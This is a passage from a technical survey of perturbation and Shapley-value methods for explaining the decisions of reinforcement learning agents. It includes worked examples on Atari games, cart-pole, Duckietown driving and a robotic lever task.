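Both outputs come from the same run of the network, so the second map needs no further queries. The two maps often highlight different things. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces along the top. One such agent's value map was nearly blank, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and did so for the next 70 frames. The policy map of a trained agent centred on the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted a new target while the value map still highlighted an alien that the agent had just destroyed. The value map moved to the new target when the agent fired. Greydanus and colleagues found these patterns by watching videos, so the findings describe selected moments and were not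 measured over whole games.

Blurring leaves a region of uniform colour unchanged, so the interior of a large plain object scores zero even if the policy depends on its colour.

The squared change in logits also counts effects that do not influence the choice of action. In the invented cart-pole policy from the opening section, setting the cart's position to zero lowers both logits by 1.0, for a score of 1.0. Setting the pole's angle to zero lowers the logit for right by 0.5 and raises the logit for left by 0.5, for a score of 0.25. Position scores four times as high as the angle, although zeroing it does not change the probability of either push. Squaring also discards the direction of each change and exaggerates large changes, since doubling a change quadruples its score.

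### Perturbing the memory

The agents of Greydanus and colleagues are recurrent, so each action also depends on a memory vector carried over from earlier frames. The blur alters only the current frame and leaves this vector as it was. To score the memory, the researchers needed a different change, because its entries have no spatial arrangement and blurring neighbours together would be meaningless. They shrank the whole vector by 1%:

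$$c' = 0.99\,c$$

This slightly weakens the memory relative to information from the current frame. The resulting change in the policy's output is the score for that step. The scores show when the memory matters but not what it contains.

In Pong and Breakout, the memory scored highest just before the ball reached the paddle, but in Space Invaders the pattern was unclear. Greydanus and colleagues call the results preliminary because the policy may be most sensitive to any change at that moment. As a control, one could shrink the vector that encodes the current frame by the same 1%. If that vector's score peaked at the same moment, the peak would not be specific to memory.

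### Object masking

A player of Ms. Pac-Man thinks in terms of ghosts and pellets rather than pixels. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score whole objects. They locate each object by template matching, which slides a small reference picture across the frame and finds where it fits best. They then paint over the object in the background colour and compute

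$$S = Q(o, a^*) - Q(o', a^*)$$

Under this rule, the score is positive for a "good" object, whose removal lowers the expected return of the chosen action, and negative for a "bad" object, whose removal raises it. This distinction, which is lost when scores are squared, is useful in a game where some objects are food and others are enemies.

If the background is plain, filling with its colour also avoids the foreign shape that a grey square adds. The map is easy to read, but it can only show objects that someone has supplied a template for. If no template covers the walls of the maze, the walls get no score, however much they affect the agent's movements.

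A "good" object is also not necessarily a reason for the action. Suppose an agent moves left, and removing its last spare life from the frame lowers the Q-values of all moves by the same amount. The spare life then has a high positive score for moving left, but it would have had the same score for moving right.

### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that both of the rules above mark features as important even when they have little to do with the action being explained. For example, in one of the paper's chess positions, a bishop move traps the opponent's rook and queen. Removing the white queen, which plays no part in the trap, lowers the value of every move by about the same amount. Removing a certain black pawn raises the value of a different move without changing the value of the bishop move. The paper's method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution),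 aims for a score that is specific, meaning that it ignores changes shared by all actions, and relevant, meaning that it discounts changes that mainly concern other actions.

Specificity comes from applying softmax to the Q-values. This gives the chosen action $a^*$ a share between 0 and 1:

$$P(o, a^*) = \frac{e^{Q(o, a^*)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(o, a)}}$$

The change in that share is

$$\Delta p = P(o, a^*) - P(o', a^*)$$

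Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the shares unchanged, so a feature that affects all actions equally has $\Delta p = 0$.

For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies softmax to the remaining ones:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(o, a) = \frac{e^{Q(o, a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq a^*} e^{Q(o, a')}}$$

It then measures how far these shares have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

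$$D = \sum_{a \neq a^*} P_{\text{rem}}(o', a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(o', a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(o, a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the remaining actions keep their shares, and it has no upper limit. SARFA converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1 and combines this with $\Delta p$ through the harmonic mean:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either of its two inputs is low. A plain average would not have this property.

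#### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent in a maze can move left, move right or wait. These actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so the agent moves left. The table shows the effect of hiding a pellet, a spare life or a ghost. The column for half the squared change uses the Q-values as logits.

| Feature hidden | Q-values (left, right, wait) | Fall in Q-value of left | Half the squared change | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
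|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Spare life | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.375 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ghost | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The share of moving left is 0.67 in the original frame. Without the pellet it falls to 0.31, so $\Delta p$ is 0.36. The other two actions keep their Q-values, so the divergence is 0 and $K$ is 1. The score is $2 \times 0.36 / 1.36$, or about 0.53.

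Without the ghost, waiting becomes the best action. The share of moving left falls to 0.24, although its Q-value is unchanged. Among the remaining actions, the share of moving right falls from 0.73 to 0.12, and the share of waiting rises from 0.27 to 0.88. This gives a divergence of 0.83 and reduces $K$ to 0.55.

The object-masking rule uses only the Q-value of moving left, so it scores the pellet and the spare life equally and misses the ghost. The blur rule adds up changes over all actions. It ranks the ghost first because of the large rise for waiting, and it ranks the spare life above the pellet because the spare life produces three changes of 1.5 and the pellet only one. SARFA ranks the pellet first and scores the spare life at zero.

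SARFA only partly discounts the ghost. The relevance term $K$ lowers the ghost's score from 0.59, which it would be if $K$ were 1, to 0.48, just below the pellet's. $\Delta p$ is large because the chosen action's share can fall either when that action gets worse or when a rival action improves. But Puri and colleagues intend features like this, such as the black pawn, to score low.

Whether the ghost should score low depends on what the score is meant to explain. The ghost has no effect on the expected return of moving left, so it does not explain why that move is good. But the agent would have waited if the ghost were absent, so the ghost explains why the agent moved at all.

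The harmonic mean gives different results from simpler ways of combining $K$ and $\Delta p$. A plain average would give the spare life 0.50, although hiding it does not change the relative appeal of any action. Taking the smaller of the two values would rank the ghost above the pellet, at 0.42 against 0.36. Puri and colleagues compared several combinations on 100 chess puzzles in which experts had marked the important pieces, and the harmonic mean best matched the experts' markings. That test measures agreement with human judgement, not with how the program works.

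Huber and colleagues offer some support for SARFA's focus on the action. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the in-game score, though the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good guide to the value of the current situation, but it seldom shows which move is better.

#### Limits of the formula

SARFA scores depend on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten divides the Q-values by ten and leaves the best action the same, but it brings the softmax shares closer together. In the example, the pellet would then score 0.066 and the ghost 0.067, which reverses their order. Multiplying the original rewards by ten would give 1.00 for the pellet and 0.17 for the ghost. SARFA scores from agents with different reward scales are therefore not comparable.

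With only two actions, as in the cart-pole task, only one action is left when the chosen one is excluded. Its share is always 1, so $K$ is always 1 and the relevance term has no effect.

The formula also assumes that hiding the feature makes the chosen action less attractive. If hiding it makes the action more attractive, $\Delta p$ is negative and the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1. An implementation has to handle such cases separately, for example by setting the score to zero.

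Huber and colleagues print the SARFA formula with the divergence itself as $K$. Taken literally, their version would reverse the discount and give the pellet a score of 0, so the original formula is the one to implement.

### RISE and LIME

Two general-purpose methods, RISE and LIME, hide many parts of the observation at once. Both come from work on classifiers.

RISE makes $N$ random masks. For each mask it draws a coarse grid, sets each cell to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise, and enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the frame. Multiplying the frame by the mask $M_n$ turns the hidden parts black. The score of pixel $i$ is

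$$S_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(o \odot M_n)\, M_n(i)$$

A pixel's score is approximately the average output over the masks that left the pixel visible. If the Q-value tends to be high when the ball is visible, the ball's pixels score high. A pixel with no influence scores roughly the overall average instead of zero, so only the differences between pixels' scores are meaningful.

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It hides random combinations of them, queries the policy each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

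$$f(o_n) \approx w_0 + \sum_j w_j\, v_{nj}$$

Here $v_{nj}$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in altered observation $o_n$ and 0 if it is hidden. The fit gives more weight to altered observations that resemble the original. The coefficient $w_j$ is the score of superpixel $j$. LIME approximates the policy near one observation as a sum of separate contributions, so the scores are unreliable if that approximation is poor.

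LIME's scores depend on how the image is divided into superpixels. If the ball in Breakout shares a superpixel with some of the background, the two receive a single score. Huber and colleagues tried three common segmentation algorithms and tuned LIME separately for each.

LIME also works on named variables by sampling values around the recorded ones instead of hiding patches. Saulières found only three works that use it to explain the actions of reinforcement learning agents. One is about controlling heating and air conditioning, and another is about defending networks against long-running cyberattacks.

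### Permutation importance

Permutation importance gives a global score for a whole set of recorded observations. It shuffles the values of one feature across the record, so that each observation receives that feature's value from another moment, and leaves everything else in place. The score is the proportion of actions that change:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(o_t) \neq \pi(o_t^{\text{shuffled}})\right]$$

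where $T$ is the number of observations and the bracket counts 1 when the action differs and 0 when it does not.

For four recorded angles of 0.05, 0.02, −0.03 and −0.04 radians, the rule "push right if the pole's angle is above zero" gives the pushes right, right, left and left. Shuffling the angles into the order −0.04, 0.05, 0.02, −0.03 changes the pushes to left, right, right and left. Two of the four pushes differ, so the angle scores 0.5. In practice, researchers average the score over many shuffles. The cart's position scores zero because the rule does not use it. A gradient-based method would have missed the angle because this rule's output changes only in a jump.

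For a classifier, permutation importance normally measures the rise in prediction errors. An agent's actions usually have no correct label, so researchers compare its actions after shuffling with its original ones, as in the COOL-MC work on sepsis. One can also run the policy in its environment with the feature shuffled at every step and measure how much reward is lost.

Shuffling uses only observed values, but it can combine them into states that never occurred, such as a pole leaning far to the right with zero angular velocity.

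### Learned masks

All the methods so far apply changes that are fixed in advance or drawn at random. Learned-mask methods instead train a second network to find a small part of the frame that is enough for the policy. This network takes the frame and outputs a mask $m$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the frame by $m$ dims or blacks out the pixels with low numbers.

The usual training goal is action matching, which means the policy should choose the same action for the masked frame as for the full one. A mask of all ones would achieve this without showing which features matter, so training also penalises the total size of the mask.

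Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that action matching explains the wrong thing. An agent learns to collect reward, and two slightly different actions may earn the same amount. A car that avoids a collision by steering left by 0.12 does as well as one that steers by 0.15. A mask trained to reproduce the exact angle may include details that make no difference to the outcome. They therefore ask that the masked frame lead to the same reward:

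$$\tilde r = -\Big(R\big(o, \pi(o)\big) - R\big(o, \pi(o \odot m)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $R$ is the environment's reward for an action. The full objective adds the penalty on size:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\tilde r] - \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The symbol $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, and $\alpha$ determines how strongly training favours a small mask. In the game Air Raid, the mask highlighted almost the entire frame when $\alpha = 0$. As $\alpha$ increased, the background and buildings faded first, while the player and aircraft remained the most prominent.

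The reward comes from the environment, whose workings are unknown, so the gradient of the reward with respect to the mask can't be computed. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the search for a mask as a new reinforcement learning problem, with $\tilde r$ as the reward. Each episode lasts a single step, because in longer episodes the masked and unmasked policies would reach different states and comparing their rewards would be misleading.

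#### The driving experiment

They tested the idea in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewarded speed and staying on the right side of the road, with penalties for obstacles and for leaving the lane. The road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. The action-matching mask highlighted all three lines, while the reward-based mask highlighted mainly the white line on the right.

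The researchers then removed lines from the road and measured the original policy's return. Removing the yellow line barely changed the return, removing the left white line lowered it slightly, and removing the right white line lowered it sharply. They conclude that the attention to the yellow line was redundant. A variant that matched actions but trained the mask with reinforcement learning also highlighted the yellow line, so the highlighting came from the goal of matching actions, not the training method.

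This supports using the reward-based mask to identify which features protect the agent's performance. It is weaker evidence that the policy did not use the yellow line. Yang and colleagues suggest that the line helps determine the car's exact position and therefore its action. They also retrained the policy on a road with no yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line. They take this as proof that the highlight was irrelevant, since the agent had never learned from the line, but a network can react to an object that was absent from its training, so the line may still have affected the action, as the mask indicated.

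Yang and colleagues accept that action matching is better for predicting what the agent will do and compare the reward-based features to a "safety boundary". The two masks differ in much the same way as scores for behaviour and scores for outcomes.

#### Sparse rewards and comparisons

Sparse rewards cause another difficulty. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps had a non-zero reward. On most other steps, every action earns zero, so a mask could hide the whole frame without affecting the immediate reward. Yang and colleagues regard their Atari results as evidence that the method works for such games, but they also offer a version that compares the total reward over several steps. When this version used ten steps in Duckietown, the mask still highlighted the white lines, but further ahead of the car.

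In another test, the policy played while seeing only the pixels that each method had highlighted. In the racing game Enduro, the average return was 2,802 with the reward-based mask, 2,755 with an action-matching mask, 1,741 with the blur method and 820 with a gradient method. The comparison favours the learned masks because, unlike blur and gradient maps, they are trained to keep the policy working on masked frames.

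### The choice of baseline value

A score always compares a feature's actual value with a particular alternative. In the invented cart-pole example, the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and the policy pushes right with probability 0.88. The table shows the effect of replacing the angle with different values while keeping the cart's position and the angular velocity fixed.

| Replacement for the pole's angle | Probability of right | Fall |
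|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average over −0.1, 0 and 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

With a replacement of zero, the policy still favors pushing right, so someone who saw only the chosen action would conclude that the angle did not matter. With −0.1, the policy favors pushing left, and the angle appears decisive. Both results are valid because zero tests the policy's response to an upright pole, while −0.1 tests its response to a pole leaning clearly to the left.

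Zero is not a neutral value for the pole's angle, because it means the pole is upright. Averaging over angles from recorded play better approximates what the policy would do without information about the angle, but the result depends on which games were recorded.

Images raise the same issue. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch works like deletion, but on a light background it adds an object. To measure how much this matters, Huber and colleagues started from a completely hidden frame, uncovered pixels in order of their importance scores, and tracked how fast the network's output recovered. Faster recovery means that the scores ranked influential pixels first.

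In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion with black patches gave a result for Q-values of 3.08 when the hidden frame was black, but only 0.54 when it was random noise. Switching to grey patches raised the result on noise to 2.98 and lowered the result on black to about the level of a random map. Results varied widely from frame to frame, but the same switch also raised the result on noise in Frostbite, from 0.56 to 3.54. Blurring, which is meant to avoid having to choose a colour, behaved like grey patches and did poorly on black.

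These maps therefore show how sensitive the policy is to one kind of change, not importance in general. Huber and colleagues searched 4,918 combinations of settings for the methods they compared, and no method did well on every test. They advise choosing a perturbation that is meaningful for the application. For example, a blur or a dark patch can imitate dirt that may get on a robot's camera.

Removal also cannot score what is already absent. Puri and colleagues point out that an empty square or an open file can be crucial to a chess move, but there is no piece on it to remove, so they suggest adding pieces instead. Removing a king from the board or the paddle from Pong produces a situation that cannot occur in the game, and the policy's response to it may mean little.

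### Features that back each other up

Changing one feature at a time misses features that can substitute for each other. In Duckietown, the lane has a constant width, so the position of the right white line determines where the other lines are. A policy that uses the yellow line only as a backup would perform just as well without it, because the right line is still there.

To see how the methods differ, suppose a policy outputs 1 if its input contains the right line, the yellow line or both, and 0 if it contains neither. A patch of sky has no effect on the output.

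| Method | Right line | Yellow line | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, each feature visible half the time | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learned mask with a size penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding both lines lowers the output, but hiding either one alone does not change it. Occlusion, local blur, object masking and SARFA alter one feature at a time, so they score both lines as irrelevant.

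RISE and LIME include the case where both lines are hidden, and they give both lines credit. In RISE, the sky scores 0.75, the average output over all masks that show it, and the lines score higher. LIME's scores depend on how it weights the samples. If it gives much more weight to observations close to the original, the one with both lines hidden has little influence, and both lines' scores fall towards zero.

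The learned mask keeps only one line because one is enough and a second would increase the penalty. It could equally have kept the yellow line. A dark area in such a mask therefore means that the policy can work without that feature as long as the highlighted ones remain, though the policy may still use it.

The opposite error occurs when two features have an effect only together. If the output were 1 only when both lines are visible, hiding either one would lower it by 1. The two scores would add up to 2, although the output can fall by no more than 1.

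Puri and colleagues acknowledge that treating features independently may produce incorrect maps, and propose changing several at once. Testing every combination is difficult because the number doubles with each additional feature, from 1,024 for ten features to more than a million for twenty. RISE and LIME therefore test only a random sample, so two runs on the same observation can give somewhat different scores.

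## How do Shapley-value methods divide credit among features?

Hiding one feature at a time gives no credit to features that can replace each other, and too much to features that only work together. The Shapley value handles both cases by revealing the features one after another and averaging the change in output from each feature over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a reinforcement learning policy, the features are the players, and the amount to divide is an output such as the probability of pushing right.

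### A worked example

Suppose a cart-pole policy observes only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In one situation, the probability of pushing right depends on which of these features the policy receives.

| Known features | Probability of right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Angle | 0.90 |
| Velocity | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.95 |

With two features, there are two orders. If the angle comes first, it raises the probability by 0.4, and the velocity then adds 0.05. If the velocity comes first, it adds 0.1, and the angle then adds 0.35. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across the orders, which is 0.375 for the angle and 0.075 for the velocity. These values sum to 0.45, the full rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.95.

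For $n$ features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $C$ is a set of features that does not include $i$, and $v(C)$ is the policy's output given only the features in $C$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. With three features, it is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways $i$ can come second, and 1/3 when $i$ comes last.

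In the previous section's road example, where either the right or the yellow line is enough for an output of 1, each line scores 0.5 and the sky scores 0. If the policy needed both lines, each would again score 0.5, and the total would match the change in output.

### The four properties

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known. Integrated gradients have the same property under the name completeness.
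- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of other features receive the same score.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never adds anything scores zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sum of the scores for each. The score for the gap between two Q-values is therefore the gap between the two scores.

Each property rules out some ways of dividing the credit. For example, nullity rules out dividing the total equally among all features, which would satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity but give the patch of sky a third of the credit.

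A player's Shapley value measures how much the player changes the outcome, which can differ from the player's size. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with two parties of 49 members and one of 2, where passing a law takes a majority. Any two parties can pass a law, but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

### Filling in the hidden features

In the worked example, we assumed that the policy pushes right with probability 0.9 when given only the angle. A trained network cannot compute this probability from the angle alone because it needs a value for every input. Someone has to choose values for the hidden features, and the four properties do not help with that choice.

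Marginal fill-in draws the hidden values from recorded observations without regard to the known ones:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(o_C, O_{\bar C})\big]$$

where $o_C$ are the known values and $O_{\bar C}$ are values for the hidden features from a random moment in the record. Conditional fill-in uses only recorded observations that agree with the known values:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(O) \mid O_C = o_C\big]$$

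Like permutation importance, marginal fill-in can produce combinations of feature values that never occur. Conditional fill-in avoids them, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy does not use.

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that passes two junctions. At the first, the road sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles, and the car turns left. Under conditional fill-in, the arrow and the distance each score 0.25 for the right turn, because either one reveals which junction the car has reached. A car that reads only the arrow gets the same scores as a car that reads both, because the two cars act alike at both junctions. Marginal fill-in would give the arrow-only car 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, but it would have to query the policy with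 signs that do not exist.

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional fill-in because they argue that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. They also argue that trained networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so a feature with no influence is rare. This second argument does not fully answer the objection, because conditional fill-in would still give the distance half of the credit if the network barely used it.

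Training a new policy for each set of features would explain the new policies instead of the original one. Replacing hidden values with a special marker would not work either, because a policy trained without the marker would not have learned to treat it as missing information.

#### The robotic lever

Causal fill-in sets the known features to their values and lets the features that depend on them change accordingly. To see how the three kinds of fill-in differ, suppose that the angle of a robot arm's joint completely determines the arm's distance from a lever, and that the policy uses only one of these two features. The table shows each feature's share of the credit under each kind.

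| Fill-in | Policy uses distance only: joint, distance | Policy uses joint only: joint, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Marginal fill-in credits only the feature the policy uses. When the policy uses the distance, causal fill-in also credits the joint for its indirect effect through the distance. It gives the distance no credit when the policy uses only the joint, because changing the distance does not move the joint.

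Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, tested this difference on a real robot arm that has to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The policy observes eight numbers: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distance to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs a movement for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper.

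At a moment when the arm was pushing the lever, marginal fill-in gave more credit to the distances, and causal fill-in gave more to the joint angles. Both methods gave the gripper's opening little credit for moving the joints. Remman and colleagues favour the causal scores, arguing that a policy can hardly control joints without knowing where they are.

Remman and colleagues base their preference on intuition, and part of the result comes from assumptions built into the method. Causal fill-in requires a person to specify which features affect which. They placed the joint angles before the distances, and they attribute the joints' higher scores to this ordering. The software also required some false links. They had to give the target angle a place in the ordering, although it has no causal connection to the other features, and they had to list the joints as causes of the gripper's opening.

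### Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP

The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so most software approximates the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee introduced the SHAP tools for this purpose in 2017. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose version, works like LIME but fits its linear model with different weights:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_C w(C)\Big(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

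The scores must also sum to the full change in output. With the weights $w(C)$, the solution equals the Shapley values when the fit includes every set. With four features, each set of one or three features has weight 0.25, and each set of two has weight 0.125.

In the worked example, the angle alone adds 0.4 and the velocity alone adds 0.1, for a sum of 0.5. The scores must sum to 0.45, and the two sets have equal weight, so the fit subtracts 0.025 from each. This gives 0.375 and 0.075, as before.

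Kernel SHAP is a perturbation-based method because it uses marginal fill-in and needs only the policy's outputs. DeepSHAP works backwards through the network. For each unit, it measures how much the input and output change between a baseline observation and the real one, and divides the output change by the input change. It multiplies these ratios from layer to layer, much as backpropagation multiplies derivatives, and then multiplies the result by each feature's change from the baseline. With several baseline observations, it averages the scores.

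Saturation does not distort the ratios because they cover the whole change from the baseline. In the saturated policy from the section on gradients, the tanh unit's input rises from 0 to 3 and its output rises from 0 to 0.995. DeepSHAP therefore gives the pole's angle the full 0.995.

DeepSHAP's scores can differ from the exact Shapley values. Suppose that a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 2)$, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0 for each. The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. From the baseline, the ReLU's input rises by 3, with 2 coming from $a$ and 1 from $b$, while its output rises by 1. DeepSHAP multiplies each feature's contribution by the ratio 1/3, which gives 2/3 to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$. Integrated gradients produce the same scores as DeepSHAP. For all three methods, the scores sum to 1, the full change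 in output.

The Shapley value defines a fair score but not how to compute it, so the SHAP tools include both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods. A third variant, TreeSHAP, is for decision trees.

### Three different games

Many researchers have applied the SHAP tools directly to a policy or a value estimate. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that neither application explains how well the agent performs. Their framework, SVERL, and its extended version of 2025 define a separate game for each of the three targets:

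- **Behaviour:** $v(C)$ is the probability of an action when the policy knows only the features in $C$. Conditional fill-in supplies the rest.
- **Prediction:** $v(C)$ is the estimated return, again with conditional fill-in.
- **Outcome:** $v(C)$ is the return that the agent would actually obtain if it chose its action in the current state knowing only the features in $C$, and acted with full information everywhere else.

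The prediction game measures how an observer's forecast would change if the observer had less information, while the agent still sees everything. The behaviour game measures how the agent's action would change if the agent had less information, but not the consequences of that change.

The self-driving car example illustrates all three games. Each turn deducts 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, both directions lead to the destination by routes of equal length. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map.

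| Junction | What the game explains | All features known | None known | Arrow's score | Distance's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Predicted return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First | Actual return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Predicted return | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
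| Second | Actual return | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but does not affect the return, so a high behaviour score would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of importance for performance. The predicted return falls because the sign shows that the car is still far away. At the second junction, the behaviour scores are the same, but the sign is now worth 5 points to the car.

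Conversely, prediction scores can be zero for features that affect the outcome. In a game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its value estimate is the same for every position. All prediction scores are therefore zero, even when the agent must block a winning move or lose. In that case, the outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks that reveal the threat.

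The contrast is unusually sharp in these examples because they use a constant value or equal routes. Beechey and colleagues also compared prediction and outcome scores in every state of a randomly built grid of 80 states and found persistent differences. In one state of another grid, the horizontal coordinate of the agent's position contributed more than the vertical coordinate to the probability of the best action. The two coordinates still contributed equally to the agent's return because the horizontal coordinate also raised the probability of the worst action.

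#### Negative outcome scores

An outcome score can be negative. In a taxi task, the destination had a negative score before the taxi picked up its passenger, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive there too early.

The score does not imply that hiding the destination would improve the working agent, because it averages over situations in which the agent also lacks other information. An agent that acts optimally with full information cannot do better with less. Measuring the effect of losing a single feature requires removing that feature alone.

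SVERL also has a global version of the outcome game, which hides features in every state rather than in just one and averages the scores over the states the agent visits. This version suits questions such as which road markings matter most to a fleet of self-driving cars.

### Learning to estimate the scores

Beechey and colleagues calculated exact scores for a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as close to the feasible limit. FastSVERL, a method from *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), replaces the exact calculation with trained networks.

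For behaviour scores, the method trains two networks:

1. The first network receives an observation with some features replaced by a marker, and learns to predict the original policy's action probabilities. Different observations can look identical once the features are hidden, so the best it can do is predict their average. That average is the value $v(C)$ with conditional fill-in.
2. The second network receives the full observation and outputs a score for every feature. It learns from the same weighted fit as Kernel SHAP, with $v(C)$ from the first network. A final correction spreads any remainder equally so that the scores have the right sum.

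The marker causes no difficulty here because the first network is trained on inputs that contain it. Outcome scores require another network, which estimates the return for each combination of a state and a set of known features.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy in a small version of Mastermind, the code-breaking game, with 8 features and 53 states. Every network reached a mean squared error below 0.01, though networks that learned from another network's estimates were less accurate than those that learned from exact values. A mean squared error of 0.01 means that estimates are typically off by about 0.1. That is more than the velocity's entire behaviour score of 0.075 in the worked example, so small behaviour scores from a network with that error deserve caution.

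In a second test, they varied the size of a many-dimensional grid. The number of training updates grew with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of features. They then used larger versions of Mastermind, the biggest with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The first network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million updates and the second between 0.71 and 0.78 million, with no clear increase as these versions got larger.

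Computing exact scores is infeasible at that size, so these runs can't confirm that the scores are right, only that training stabilizes. The second network learns to explain the first network's estimates, including their errors. *BXRL* (2026) also describes this approximation error as a drawback of sharing the computation across states.

One variant removes the first network. Each time it needs $v(C)$, it draws a single state that agrees with the known features and uses the policy's output there. Each value is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. Beechey and Şimşek say that continuous observations, such as sensor readings, remain difficult. Two such readings are almost never identical, so recorded data contain few states that agree on the known features.

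They also tried to keep the scores up to date while the agent was still learning. Errors rose sharply when the policy improved quickly if the explanation networks were updated only once or twice per policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 updates.

### Using the scores to build or train policies

Some researchers use Shapley values to help build a simpler policy or a better agent. Li, Siddique and Cao proposed SILVER in 2025 for tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. It computes Shapley values for many states, finds the boundary between the values that accompany one action and those that accompany the other, and fits a linear rule to that boundary.

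*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER to Atari games with more actions. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, the method sorts the lists of Shapley values into nine clusters and finds one boundary point for each of the 36 pairs of clusters. It converts each point back into a state, records the action the original policy would take there, and fits a decision tree or a regression to the results. The conversion is a weak step because different states can have the same Shapley values. Thirty-six points are also few for describing a policy that plays a whole game.

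ReShap drops the boundary points. Qian and colleagues trained the simpler policy on every state that the original policy visited in 1,000 episodes. They tested the method on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, and on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The table shows the decision tree's return as a percentage of the original agent's, for agents trained with DQN and PPO.

| Task | DQN | PPO |
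|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | About 100 | About 100 |
| RoadRunner | 98.9 | 102.7 |
| LunarLander | 45.6 | 81.8 |

These results are not evidence for the Shapley values, which ReShap computes to describe the policy, because the tree learns only from the recorded states and actions and would be the same without them. In the two Atari games, the scores apply to 16 unnamed outputs of an image-processing network. In LunarLander, the features are physical quantities, and vertical velocity had the highest average score for all the agents, which fits a task that depends on a soft landing.

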